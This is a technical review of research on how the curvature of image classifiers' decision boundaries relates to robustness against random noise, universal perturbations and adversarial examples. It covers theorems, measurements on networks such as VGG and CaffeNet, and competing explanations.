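The equation that Fawzi and colleagues print before this one has sin θ where sin²θ belongs, but the root is correct. They show that r′ is at most 1 + 2.25·κr·tan²θ times r/cos θ, provided that κr·tan²θ is at most 0.2. By the affine theorem, tan²θ is at most ζ₂d/m with high probability, which gives the factor 1 + 2.25q.

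The lower bound uses the ball on the other side of the boundary, which lies in the region of class c and contains x. No perturbation that keeps x inside this ball can change the classifier's output to k, so the distance from x to the ball's surface, measured within S, is a lower bound. The shortest perturbations within S to a sphere and to its tangent plane point in the same direction, so a single slice again suffices. This time the circle curves around the input and is closer to it than the line is, by a fraction of at most 0.625·κr·tan²θ.

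Suppose r = 1, d/m = 100 and R = 500, and the subspace perturbation to the tangent plane is exactly 10 units long. In that direction, the circular boundary is 11.25 units away if it bends away from the input and 9.17 units away if it bends around it. The theorem's upper and lower bounds are 14.5 and 8.75, so its constants leave some slack, especially in the upper bound. Some condition on R is unavoidable, because once R falls below about 198, the path misses a boundary that bends away from the input, and the argument gives no upper bound.

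The stated probability is also lower than it needs to be, because the proof counts the same possible failure twice. Both limits hold whenever the affine theorem's limits hold for the tangent plane, which happens with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

### More than two classes

A classifier with L classes has a boundary between c and each of the L − 1 others, and some of these may be very far away or not exist. The condition on κ_kΔ_k would fail for such a class even though the class has no influence on the result. Corollary 1 therefore ignores every class with

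Δ_k ≥ 1.45·√ζ₂·√(d/m)·Δ,

where Δ is the stability radius, the smallest of the Δ_k. If the curvature condition holds for all the remaining classes, then

0.875·√ζ₁·√(d/m)·Δ ≤ Δ_S ≤ 1.45·√ζ₂·√(d/m)·Δ

with probability above 1 − 4(L + 2)δ. Ignoring the distant classes is harmless, because no perturbation shorter than Δ_k can reach class k, inside S or outside it.

The corollary puts a condition on each pairwise boundary, so corners where three classes meet don't violate it. But the condition compares each boundary's curvature with its distance, so a boundary ten times as far away as the nearest one needs ten times the radius of curvature.

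With 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet, the guaranteed probability is positive only if δ is below 1/4,008. A 95% guarantee requires δ ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows the results for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels with three channels, where d is 150,528. The last column gives the smallest radius of curvature that the corollary allows, as a multiple of the boundary's distance from the image.

| Subspace dimensions m | √(d/m) | Guaranteed range of Δ_S/Δ | Smallest allowed radius of curvature |
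|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 62 to 74 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 123 | 46 to 910 | 2 million |
| 150 | 32 | 21 to 67 | 11,000 |
| 1,505 | 10 | 8 to 16 | 600 |

The result is informative for a subspace with 1% of the input space's dimensions, but nearly uninformative for a single random direction, because the constant ζ₂ equals e/δ² at m = 1 and small δ. The curvature requirement is extreme because the limits must also cover the rare lines that run almost parallel to the boundary. For the half of all random lines that cross a flat boundary soonest, the same argument works only if the radius of curvature is at least about 11d, or 1.7 million, times the distance, which is still a severe condition for a result about ordinary random noise.

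### Measurements on four networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the predicted ratio on LeNet networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on two ImageNet networks, VGG-F and the much deeper VGG-19. For each network and each value of m/d they took 1,000 random images and drew a new random subspace for every image. They estimated Δ_S and Δ, divided Δ_S/Δ by √(d/m), and averaged the results. A value of 1 means perfect agreement with the flat-boundary rule.

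| m/d | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| 1/16 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.02 ± 0.03 |
| 1/36 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
| 1/64 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 |
| 1/100 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

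All the averages lie between 1.00 and 1.10. The second number in each cell is the standard deviation, part of which would appear even if the boundaries were flat. On MNIST, a subspace with m/d = 1/100 has only about eight dimensions, so the share of the gradient that it captures varies a lot. A two-class classifier with a flat boundary would give about 1.11 ± 0.33, so LeNet's 1.05 ± 0.34 shows no sign of bending. On ImageNet, a subspace with the same ratio has 1,505 dimensions, and a flat boundary would give 1.00 ± 0.02. The observed standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.08 are three to four times as large, so either the boundaries bend or the estimates of the radii contain errors.

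If curvature explains all of the excess in the VGG averages, a value of 1.04 at m/d = 1/100 implies a radius of curvature about 1,300 times the boundary's distance from the input, assuming the boundary curves away from the input equally in all directions. Curvature this small would comfortably satisfy the corollary's condition.

Fawzi and colleagues made VGG-F classify a picture of a cauliflower as an artichoke by adding each of three kinds of noise. The random noise, some 400 times as long as the smallest perturbation that changed the label, was plainly visible. Noise from a random subspace of just ten dimensions was much harder to see, and the smallest perturbation was harder still.

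Another demonstration used a subspace spanned by images of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes. Its dimension was about 1/228 of the number of pixel values. A faint pattern of these words changed the classifier's answer for a picture of a flower in a pot to "pineapple", although the picture looked the same as before. In a random subspace of this dimension, the shortest perturbation that changes the answer would be about 15 times the minimum over all directions. The paper acknowledges that the words don't form a random subspace, so the example only suggests that the rule can hold approximately for some structured subspaces.

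The √(d/m) rule doesn't hold for all subspaces. Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), in *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, repeated the measurement for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, using subspaces made of wave patterns of similar frequency. Perturbations built from broad, low-frequency patterns could be quite small, while those built from fine, high-frequency patterns had to be considerably larger relative to the rule. The network is more sensitive to some patterns than to others, and a subspace of similar patterns doesn't average over these differences as a random subspace does.

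### Whether the good fit shows low curvature

The theorem is that the ratio is close to √(d/m) if the curvature κ is low. The ratios in the experiments were close to √(d/m), and Fawzi and colleagues inferred from this that the curvature is limited. They did not measure κ, though later studies, including the one by Paiton and colleagues, measured the bending of boundaries directly. The inference would be sound only if a strongly curved boundary usually gave a ratio far from √(d/m).

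A classifier can violate the theorem's curvature condition and still behave as the theorem predicts. Suppose a classifier uses only two pixel values and assigns one class if the point they define lies inside a circle of radius R, and another class if it lies outside. For an input at the circle's centre, the stability radius Δ is R and the curvature κ is 1/R, so κΔ is 1, which is 500 times what the theorem allows for m = d/100. Yet a random subspace of m = 1,505 dimensions contains perturbations that move the two values in any direction, by about √(m/d) per unit of length. The shortest one that reaches the circle is about √(d/m)·R long, with an error of about 4%, so this classifier would easily pass a test of the theorem's prediction.

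The same argument works whenever the classifier's output near an image depends on only p directions and p is much smaller than m. Whatever the shape of the boundary in those p dimensions, the ratio is √(d/m) with a relative error of about √(p/m). A good fit to √(d/m) is therefore evidence against bending spread over very many directions. It does not rule out sharp bending in a few directions, and κ depends on the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary.

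The two-dimensional plots in the 2016 paper have a similar limitation. Each shows the boundary in a slice through an image, spanned by the smallest perturbation and one random direction. The boundaries look almost flat in these slices, except where they meet a third class. For VGG-F, Fawzi and colleagues estimated the curvature of the plotted curves and found that it would satisfy the corollary's condition for m as small as d/1,000. But a boundary between classes of ImageNet photographs has 150,527 principal curvatures, and one very sharp bend among so many flat directions would hardly affect a random slice.

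The plots also cover a limited distance. The VGG-F slice is about 250 stability radii wide, which is more than enough for subspaces of 150 dimensions, where the sideways distance is about 32 radii, but not for a single random direction, where it is typically about 388. The slice for LeNet on MNIST covers only about 12 radii, and the boundary is visibly more curved on that scale.

Moosavi Dezfooli, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later showed slices in which the boundary bends strongly. He chose the directions of these slices deliberately and drew both axes to the same scale. He concluded that the curvature is small in random directions but can be very large in a small set of others. This is consistent with the good fit of the ratios, but it means that the fit is not evidence of a small κ.

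### Errors in the measured radii

Both radii in the experiment are estimates from DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, so they are only upper limits on the true radii. To search inside a subspace S, DeepFool projects each gradient onto S before taking a step.

This choice of attack favours the predicted result. For a given rival class, the first step has length F/‖∇F‖ in the full space and F/‖P_S∇F‖ in the subspace, where F is the score gap and P_S∇F is the part of the gradient that lies in S. For a random subspace, the ratio of these lengths is about √(d/m) whatever the shape of the boundary. DeepFool usually needs only a few steps, so the first one strongly affects the total length. The test is still somewhat informative, because both searches continue until the classifier's answer changes. If the boundary were much farther away than the first step suggested, the total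 length would be greater.

DeepFool's errors can be large in modern networks. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) improved the attack by adding a correction after each DeepFool run. The correction projects the whole perturbation onto the direction perpendicular to the boundary at the point DeepFool has reached, and the procedure then repeats from the corrected point. The median perturbation fell from 0.31 to 0.09 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and from 0.26 to 0.09 for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, so DeepFool had overestimated both medians about threefold.

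The effect on the ratio depends on how accurate the subspace search is. If both estimates are too large by the same factor, the error cancels. If the full-space estimate is three times too large and the subspace estimate is accurate, a reported 1.04 should have been about 3.1, far outside the range that the theorem predicts for low curvature. The factor of three can't be applied directly to the VGG networks of 2016. The concern is smaller for LeNet, because Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the boundary there. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular was 0.89 for a LeNet on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.14 for a ResNet-18 and 0.21 for the Wide ResNet.

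An independent test with another attack gave the same scaling. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) used projected gradient descent, which raises the network's loss in small steps while keeping the perturbation within a fixed length ε. They recorded the share of images misclassified at each ε instead of searching for the shortest perturbation. They tested subspaces of many dimensions m, using a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images. When they plotted the success rate against ε·√(m/d), the curves for different m almost coincided.

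Each subspace in the ImageNet experiment allowed changes to a random set of pixel values and kept the rest fixed. An attacker who can alter a random 1% of the values thus needs about ten times the ℓ2 length for the same success rate. In the ℓ∞ norm the curves coincided when plotted against ε·m/d instead, so the same attacker needs a hundred times the change per pixel. Both rules hold for a linear classifier, and Godfrey and colleagues took the agreement as support for the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are locally linear. The agreement makes it less likely that the 2016 result is an artefact of DeepFool. In the ℓ2 norm, however, it has the same weakness as evidence about curvature, since a classifier that depends on a few directions also follows the square-root rule.

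### The reviewers' objections

The conference published five reviews of the paper by Fawzi and colleagues. One reviewer, who otherwise praised the work, asked how anyone could know the curvature of a general classifier's boundary. Another called the contribution "somewhat incremental", objected that the curvature assumption fails for discontinuous boundaries, and noted that the paper offers no method for building a robust classifier. A third said the experiments lacked an affine classifier.

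The last objection is weak, because the affine theorem has been proved and the group had already measured the ratio for random noise on linear SVMs in 2015. The objection about discontinuities is more serious. It also applies to boundaries that are continuous but have creases, including those of the ReLU networks in the experiments. The same problem affects the first reviewer's suggestion to apply the analysis to decision trees. A tree divides the input space with flat cuts that meet at right angles, so its κ is usually infinite and the theorem doesn't cover it.

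Franceschi and colleagues removed the need for smoothness in 2018. They require only that, within some distance of the input, the boundary lies between two parallel planes, one at a distance of (1 − γ)Δ from the input and the other at (1 + γ)Δ. The bounds for a linear classifier under random noise then still hold, with the lower bound multiplied by 1 − γ and the upper bound by 1 + γ. The condition allows small creases, as well as a narrow gap far away, which could make κ enormous. It must still hold over a long distance, of the order of √d·Δ. But the result holds even if a small share of the points violates the condition, so the boundary can bend sharply in a few rare directions. This condition fits the evidence from random slices much better than a limit on κ does.

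Their experiments also tested prediction more strictly. They adjusted one constant on a linear classifier for digits and reused it unchanged for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images. The formula accurately predicted how much random noise the network tolerated in all the ℓp norms they tried, although it still relied on DeepFool for the stability radius. They also predicted how coarsely an image's pixel values could be rounded before its label changed. The prediction was a good approximation on 8,000 images, most of which kept their label with only 3 bits, or eight levels, despite visible damage.

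### The size of the two radii

Theorem 2 relates two radii but doesn't determine the size of either. Suppose two classifiers have flat boundaries, one at a distance of 0.1 from a photograph and the other at 10. For m = d/100, the shortest perturbations in a random subspace have lengths of about 1 and 100. Both classifiers satisfy the theorem, although the first can be fooled by a perturbation a hundred times smaller. Low curvature explains why a classifier that is very sensitive to adversarial perturbations can tolerate much more random noise, but not why the boundary is so close.

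The condition is easiest to satisfy when the boundary is close, because it limits the product κΔ. With m = d/100 and ζ₂ near 1, a boundary with a radius of curvature of 1,000 meets the condition at a distance of 1 but not at a distance of 3. If training moved that boundary from a distance of 1 to 3 without flattening it, the classifier would become more stable, but the theorem would no longer apply.

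Fawzi and colleagues ended their paper by recommending curvature constraints to improve robustness to semi-random noise, and one reviewer asked how training could impose them. The bounds don't show that such constraints would help. A flatter boundary narrows the range in which Δ_S/Δ can lie, but Δ_S grows only if the stability radius Δ or the ratio grows, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that either will.

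## Whether a curved boundary makes a classifier more vulnerable

Several papers attribute adversarial vulnerability to the shape of the decision boundary, but they appear to contradict each other. In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues argued that flat boundaries help classifiers resist random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial perturbations to networks being too linear, which would make their boundaries nearly flat. Then *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) argued that "it is, on the contrary, the large curvature" that makes networks vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single changes that alter the answer on most images. Three of its five authors had also written the 2016 paper. In his thesis, Moosavi-Dezfooli called the conflict between the two results a "seeming paradox".

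### The radius when the score bends

For an affine score gap F with a gradient of length g, the stability radius is F/g. If the score isn't affine, its slope changes on the way to the boundary. Suppose that along every straight line near the input, the second derivative of the score gap is at least −M. A perturbation r of length t can then lower the gap by at most gt through the initial slope and by at most ½Mt² through the steepening:

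F(x + r) ≥ F(x) − gt − ½Mt².

The answer can't change while the right-hand side is positive. Setting it to zero and solving for t gives

Δ(x) ≥ (√(g² + 2MF) − g)/M.

As M approaches zero, the limit approaches F/g. For F = 1 and g = 2, the limit is 0.5 at M = 0, 0.33 at M = 6 and 0.25 at M = 16.

In their 2018 paper on curvature regularization, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved the same bound for the training loss, assuming the loss is exactly quadratic near the input. They also derived an upper bound by moving the input along the direction in which the loss bends most. Only the gradient's component along this direction contributes, so it replaces g in the formula. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, this component averaged 0.43 of the gradient's length. With that proportion, the radius lies between 0.33 and 0.45 at M = 6, and between 0.25 and 0.30 at M = 16.

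M describes the curvature of the score, which can differ from the curvature of the boundary. Let s be the distance moved straight towards the boundary and u the distance moved sideways. With the score gap 1 − 2s − ½Ms², the radius equals the lower bound exactly, even though the boundary consists of flat planes. With 1 − 2s − ½Mu², the boundary is a parabola that curves round the input. The radius stays at 0.5 up to M = 4, then falls to 0.47 at M = 6 and 0.33 at M = 16. This is because the boundary point straight ahead, at distance 0.5, has curvature M/2 and remains the nearest point until that curvature exceeds 1/0.5 = 2.

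Bending away from the input has the opposite effect. The score gap 1 − 2s + ½M(s² + u²) levels off as the input moves, so the radius grows with M:

Δ(x) = (g − √(g² − 2MF))/M.

At M = 1.5 the radius is 0.67, and the other class occupies a ball whose centre is 1.33 from the input. At M = 2 that ball shrinks to a single point at distance 1 from the input, and for larger M the other class disappears.

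Even a flat boundary can be very close to the input, since F may be small or g large. Reducing the score's curvature may not increase the radius if the slope also increases. For example, the lower bound on the radius is 0.25 for M = 16 and g = 2, and the radius itself is also 0.25 for M = 0 and g = 4. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore say that lower curvature gives a larger radius when the other quantities stay fixed.

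### Universal perturbations and flat boundaries

A vector v is a universal perturbation if it is short and adding it changes the classifier's answer on at least a fraction 1 − δ of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli's algorithm for finding one starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images. If adding v doesn't yet change the answer on an image, the algorithm adds to v the smallest further perturbation that carries the image across the boundary.

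The 2017 analysis gives conditions under which such vectors must exist. Let r(x) be the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer at x. This perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. The theorems assume that r(x) has length 1 for every image, so all lengths are in units of the stability radius. In the flat model, the boundary for each image x is flat and passes through x + r(x). A vector v that moves one image towards its boundary may move another away, so this model counts a success if either v or −v changes the answer.

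Suppose that the perpendiculars r(x) almost lie in a subspace S of m dimensions, so that the part of each r(x) inside S has length at least 1 − ξ. The first theorem then guarantees a vector v of length

√(em) / (δ(1 − ξ))

for which v or −v changes the answer on at least a share 1 − δ of images. The proof draws v at random from S. For any single image, v reaches far enough along r(x) with probability at least 1 − δ, so the expected share of changed answers is also at least 1 − δ. Some particular v must do at least as well as this average.

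Suppose the perpendiculars to the decision boundaries lie in an m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The length a random vector from this subspace needs to change the classifier's label grows as √m, while the length needed for random noise in the whole space grows as √d. A linear classifier with L classes fits this model well, because the perpendiculars to its boundaries are differences between L weight vectors and span at most L − 1 dimensions. For 1,000 classes and 150,528 pixel values, a random vector from the subspace can be about 12 times shorter than one from the whole space.

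Moosavi Dezfooli found that the perpendiculars to the decision boundary of CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, also concentrate in relatively few directions. A random vector of length 2,000 from the 100 most important directions changed the answer on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. Jetley and colleagues found that for AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet, the average image had length 26,800 and the smallest perturbation that changed its answer had length 64. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is therefore about 7% of the image's length, but some 30 times as long as a perturbation made for that image alone.

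Flat boundaries alone would produce roughly this result. If the perpendiculars to them lie in the 100-dimensional subspace, the vector's component along any one perpendicular has a standard deviation of 200, so it exceeds 64 towards the boundary about 37% of the time. A random vector can't succeed much more than half the time in this model, because it points away from the nearest boundary as often as towards it.

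### Universal perturbations and shared curvature

Curvature removes this limit. If the boundary curves round the image in direction v, a large enough step along either v or −v reaches it. A sideways step never reaches a flat boundary, but if the boundary is a circle of radius R and the image is one unit inside it, the sideways distance to the boundary is √(2R − 1). This distance is 4.4 for R = 10 and 14.1 for R = 100.

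The second theorem requires a subspace S of m dimensions in which most directions have this kind of curvature near almost every image. More precisely, for a random v in S, the slice through the image spanned by r(x) and v must satisfy the following condition with probability at least 1 − β: the answer has changed at x + w, for every w in the slice within the length considered, if

κ‖w − r(x)‖² + r(x)·(w − r(x)) ≥ 0.

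This says that the image's class lies inside a circle of radius 1/(2κ) that touches the boundary at x + r(x). (The paper draws the radius as 1/κ, but its formulas omit the usual factor of ½ from the second-order term. Its main text also prints one inequality the wrong way round, which the proof corrects.) Some vector of length at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

then changes the answer on at least a share 1 − δ − β of images.

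Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove this by substituting a random vector v of length ρ from S into the condition. The left-hand side contains κρ², which grows quickly with ρ, and a term proportional to v·r(x), which may be negative. In many dimensions, a random v is almost perpendicular to r(x), so the second term is small and κρ² outweighs it once ρ is large enough. Averaging over images completes the proof as before. If R = 10, then κ = 0.05, and for m = 100 and δ = 0.1 the guaranteed length is 9.4 stability radii.

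The paper concludes that sufficiently large curvature guarantees small universal perturbations. But the circle has to contain the ball in which the answer is stable, so κ can't exceed ½ when lengths are measured in units of the stability radius. The theorem can therefore explain why a vector a few times longer than the stability radius works on many images at once, but not why the radius itself is small, since it only gives lengths relative to that radius.

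To test the theorem on a LeNet for CIFAR-10, the group averaged the boundary's second-derivative matrices near 100 training images and kept the directions with the largest positive curvature. They then drew random vectors from these directions, each a fifth as long as the ordinary random noise needed to change most of the network's answers. Moosavi Dezfooli repeated the test on CaffeNet, using 200 images and only the most curved direction.

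| Source of the vector | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | CaffeNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random, whole space | – | 10% |
| Random, among the perpendiculars | 65% at best | 38% |
| Shared curved directions | nearly 85% | 67.2% |
| Moosavi Dezfooli's algorithm | similar to the curved directions | 85.4% |

The LeNet column is the better evidence for curvature, since both subspace methods draw vectors at random and the group tried many subspace sizes. The CaffeNet comparison doesn't refute the flat model, because it compares a random vector from 100 directions with the top direction of another list. The algorithm's lead over the perpendiculars doesn't refute it either, because the algorithm searches for a good vector instead of drawing one at random.

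The boundary curved strongly round the image in slices through the algorithm's own perturbations, but not in random slices. This gives separate support, because the algorithm doesn't use curvature. The shared subspace also explains why retraining on a few universal perturbations helps little. Vectors drawn from it can be almost perpendicular, so a network that resists some of them remains vulnerable to others. The conference version, *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018), again names shared positive curvature as the key property.

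### Whether the vulnerable directions carry accuracy

Jetley and colleagues found that ordinary networks need these strongly curved directions to classify images. They identified such directions separately for each class and then moved test images along them. One direction for "frog" made a CIFAR-10 network classify nearly any image as a frog, whether they added or subtracted it. For example, the network classified a deer with faint diamond stripes as a frog. Another direction, of negative curvature, made the network assign frog images to other classes, while flat directions had almost no effect. This explains why universal perturbations tend to push images of all kinds into a few classes, as when CaffeNet labelled a whole series of altered photographs "bubble".

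Next they kept only the images' components along selected directions. Keeping a fairly small number of the most curved directions, whether the curvature was positive or negative, preserved much of the networks' accuracy, while keeping the same number of flat directions preserved little. The perturbations produced by DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, as well as universal perturbations, were all concentrated in the directions that mattered most for accuracy.

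Curvature may be only a marker of these directions. Jetley and colleagues obtained the same pattern of accuracy from the main directions in a collection of DeepFool perturbations, without computing second derivatives. They also noticed that the score changes steeply along the curved directions. Steepness alone brings a boundary closer, so these tests can't separate its effect from that of curvature. The symmetry between adding and subtracting a direction is harder to explain with flat boundaries. Jetley and colleagues suggest that it reflects how photographs with opposite contrast can have the same label, such as a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky.

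Discarding part of the input lowers a classifier's accuracy and gives less protection than it seems to. The group shrank 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again before AlexNet classified them. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.1%. Perturbations made for the original network changed 41.65% of the answers, down from all of them without the resizing. Scaled up tenfold, the perturbations changed 88.3%, though their norm was still only about 1.5% of the images' norm.

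These experiments establish a trade-off when some directions are removed from a network that has already been trained. They don't prove that every accurate network must be vulnerable. Jetley and colleagues expect that a real solution will require networks that use the same features in a more complicated way.

### Flat boundaries that tilt towards the data

Curvature isn't necessary for a small radius. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, explain how a flat boundary can separate two classes well but pass very close to both. They first object to Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that the effect of many small pixel changes grows with the number of pixels. They argue that the classifier's score grows too, so the ratio between them need not change. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side and trained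 a linear SVM on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to fool them looked equally strong.

They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier, an SVM, has no adversarial perturbations in the usual sense. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learned to ignore the left half. The shortest path to its boundary turns the right half grey, producing an image that a person would also place between the classes.

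The account compares any linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the closer mean. Its boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two means. Let δ now stand for the angle between this line and the weight vector of another classifier. Tanay and Griffin use the angle as their measure of adversarial strength when the boundary passes midway between the means. For two equally large classes and no errors, the average stability radius is exactly

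ρ = ½‖m₁ − m₋₁‖ cos δ.

The upper limit that Fawzi and colleagues found for linear classifiers in 2015 corresponds to δ = 0. Increasing δ tilts the boundary and brings it closer to the data, and the radius approaches zero as δ approaches 90 degrees.

Tilting the boundary can leave most answers unchanged if the weight vector turns towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the data are normally distributed with variance 1 in the useful direction and 10⁻⁶ in another, and the weight vector turns towards the second direction, from 9 to 81 degrees away from the useful one. This changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of inputs, but for inputs with a negligible component in the second direction, it shrinks the distance to the boundary by a factor of cos 9°/cos 81°, or about 6.3.

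Overfitting can cause such tilts. When Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in the black-and-white task with pure noise, an SVM that tolerated errors had a tilt angle of about 3 degrees. An SVM that had to fit every training image reached 87 degrees, and barely visible noise could fool it. On MNIST 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty on large weights raised the angle from about 4 to 83 degrees. The test error was lowest at intermediate angles and rose as the SVM began to fit its training images perfectly.

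Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear version of the same problem. One of their results weakens the link with overfitting, because it shows that a classifier can generalise well and still tilt steeply. After they rescaled each pixel by its variation across the dataset, the best SVM had a test error of 1.2%, but its tilt angle was 86 degrees in the original pixel space.

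### Which claims can hold together

Much of the conflict disappears once each claim includes the perturbation it concerns, the direction of bending and the quantity that stays fixed.

| Claim | Perturbation | Bending | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundaries withstand much random noise (2016) | Random direction | Little in most directions | Stability radius |
| Curved boundaries allow universal perturbations (2017) | One vector for many images | Round the image, in shared directions | Stability radius |
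| Less bending gives a larger radius (2018) | Smallest for one image | Score steepens towards the boundary | Score gap and slope at the image |
| Tilting brings a boundary close (Tanay and Griffin) | Smallest for one image | None | Nearly all answers on the data |

A single boundary can satisfy the first two claims. Suppose images have 150,528 pixel values, the stability radius is 1, and the boundary curves round each image with radius 10 in the same ten directions and is flat in all others. Any vector of length 4.4 within those ten directions reaches the boundary of every image, so it is a universal perturbation. A typical random line reaches the boundary only after about 350 units, compared with 575 if the boundary were completely flat. If the ten directions were flattened while the nearest point stayed in place, these vectors would no longer reach the boundary, but the stability radius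 would still be 1.

The accounts still differ on overfitting. Jetley and colleagues found that training and test accuracy were almost equal when they kept only the most vulnerable directions, and that the gap widened only as they added less important ones. Tanay and Griffin's hypothesis predicts the opposite.

They also disagree about where the perturbations lie. If tilting causes them, they should lie in directions in which images hardly vary. But when Jetley and colleagues confined DeepFool to different subspaces, it needed the smallest perturbations where the images had large, recognisable components. In support of tilting, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports that adversarial training brings adversarial examples closer to the set of realistic images, and conjectures that it does so by removing the tilt. Both accounts could be partly right if ordinary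 networks rely on useful directions as well as some in which natural images hardly vary.

The dispute with Goodfellow and colleagues over linearity is partly about what should replace it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued in 2018 that networks become more robust when their loss is closer to linear. By the quadratic formula, a classifier is less robust if its score steepens towards the boundary than if the score is linear with the same gap and slope, and more robust if the score levels off.

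## Curvature in trained networks, measured and reduced

The competing explanations of vulnerability all make assumptions about how real decision boundaries curve. Fawzi and colleagues began to measure that curvature in 2017, in their study of classification regions. Their measurements and later ones suggest that an ordinary network's boundary is nearly flat in most directions and curves strongly in a few. Training that penalizes curvature makes networks much harder to fool, but it is less clear that adversarial training works for the same reason.

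### Connected regions

All the inputs that a classifier assigns to one class form a region, which might be a single piece or many separate islands around the training images. To find out which, Fawzi and colleagues looked for paths between pairs of images that CaffeNet assigns to the same class:

1. Take the midpoint of the straight line between the two images.
2. If the midpoint belongs to another class, add the smallest perturbation that returns it to the right one.
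3. Check closely spaced points on the two segments that now join the images. If any point has the wrong class, repeat the procedure on each segment.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched for paths between pairs of images that CaffeNet assigned to the same class, using 1,000 pairs in each of three settings. The first image was always a natural one. The second was another natural image, an image of a different class perturbed until CaffeNet assigned it to the first image's class, or pure noise perturbed in the same way. For every pair, they found a path that stayed inside the class's region at every point they checked. In the published version of the study, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), they report that the paths had about 10 intermediate points and were only 0.01% longer than a straight line. They acknowledge that checking sample points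 doesn't prove that the whole path stays inside the region.

The nearly straight paths are less surprising given how small the stability radii are. A path that bends once, at its midpoint, and is 0.01% longer than the straight line strays from that line by up to about 0.7% of the distance between the images. DeepFool needed perturbations of only about 0.27% of an image's norm to change CaffeNet's answers, so small detours can often bring a path back into the region. The regions are connected but not convex. A random mixture of two images from the same region stayed in it about 80% of the time, while mixtures of five or more usually did not.

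*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) extends the question from paths to loops. It tests whether a loop inside a decision region bounds a surface that also lies inside the region, and reports evidence that it does.

### A few curved directions

Fawzi and colleagues also computed the principal curvatures of the boundary at the points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for a LeNet and a Network in Network model. Most were close to zero, but a few were clearly positive or negative, and the negative ones outweighed the positive ones. This means that, on average, the boundary bulges towards a natural image. The faulty projection in their published formula may have affected the exact values, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the values themselves.

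The decision boundary curves strongly along the same directions near many images. The group collected the directions of highest curvature at 100 training images and extracted 200 common ones. The boundary also curved strongly along the leading directions near images not used in the selection. These directions look like small striped patches.

The next table shows the approximate share of squared length that several kinds of vector have in the 200-dimensional subspace. The subspace has 6.5% of the 3,072 input dimensions, so a random vector should have about 6.5% of its squared length there.

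| Vector | LeNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 6% | 6% |
| DeepFool perturbation | 41% | 36% |
| Difference between two images | 1% | 1% |

Noise inside the subspace changed many more labels than noise perpendicular to it. The last row supports Tanay and Griffin's view that adversarial perturbations exploit directions in which images hardly vary. But Jetley and colleagues found that networks need their curved directions to classify accurately. Both can be true if faint, fine detail carries much of the information a network uses.

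### Detecting perturbed images by the sign of the curvature

The smallest adversarial perturbation moves an image just across the boundary. Measured from that side, the boundary's curvature has the opposite sign, because a boundary that bulges towards the original image curves around the perturbed one. Bell and colleagues' experiments with random noise on VGG-16 also indicated that the boundary bends around the adversarial region.

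Fawzi and colleagues used this difference to build a detector of perturbed images. It estimates the average curvature along random directions for every rival class, using derivatives at the image to avoid searching for the nearest boundary point. If the average exceeds a threshold, the detector classifies the image as perturbed and takes the rival class with the highest curvature as the original label.

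On CIFAR-10, the average curvature at the boundary had the expected sign for at least 93% of natural images and 93% of perturbed ones. On ImageNet, the detector was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet with the best threshold. It recovered the original label of 92% of perturbed images for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19.

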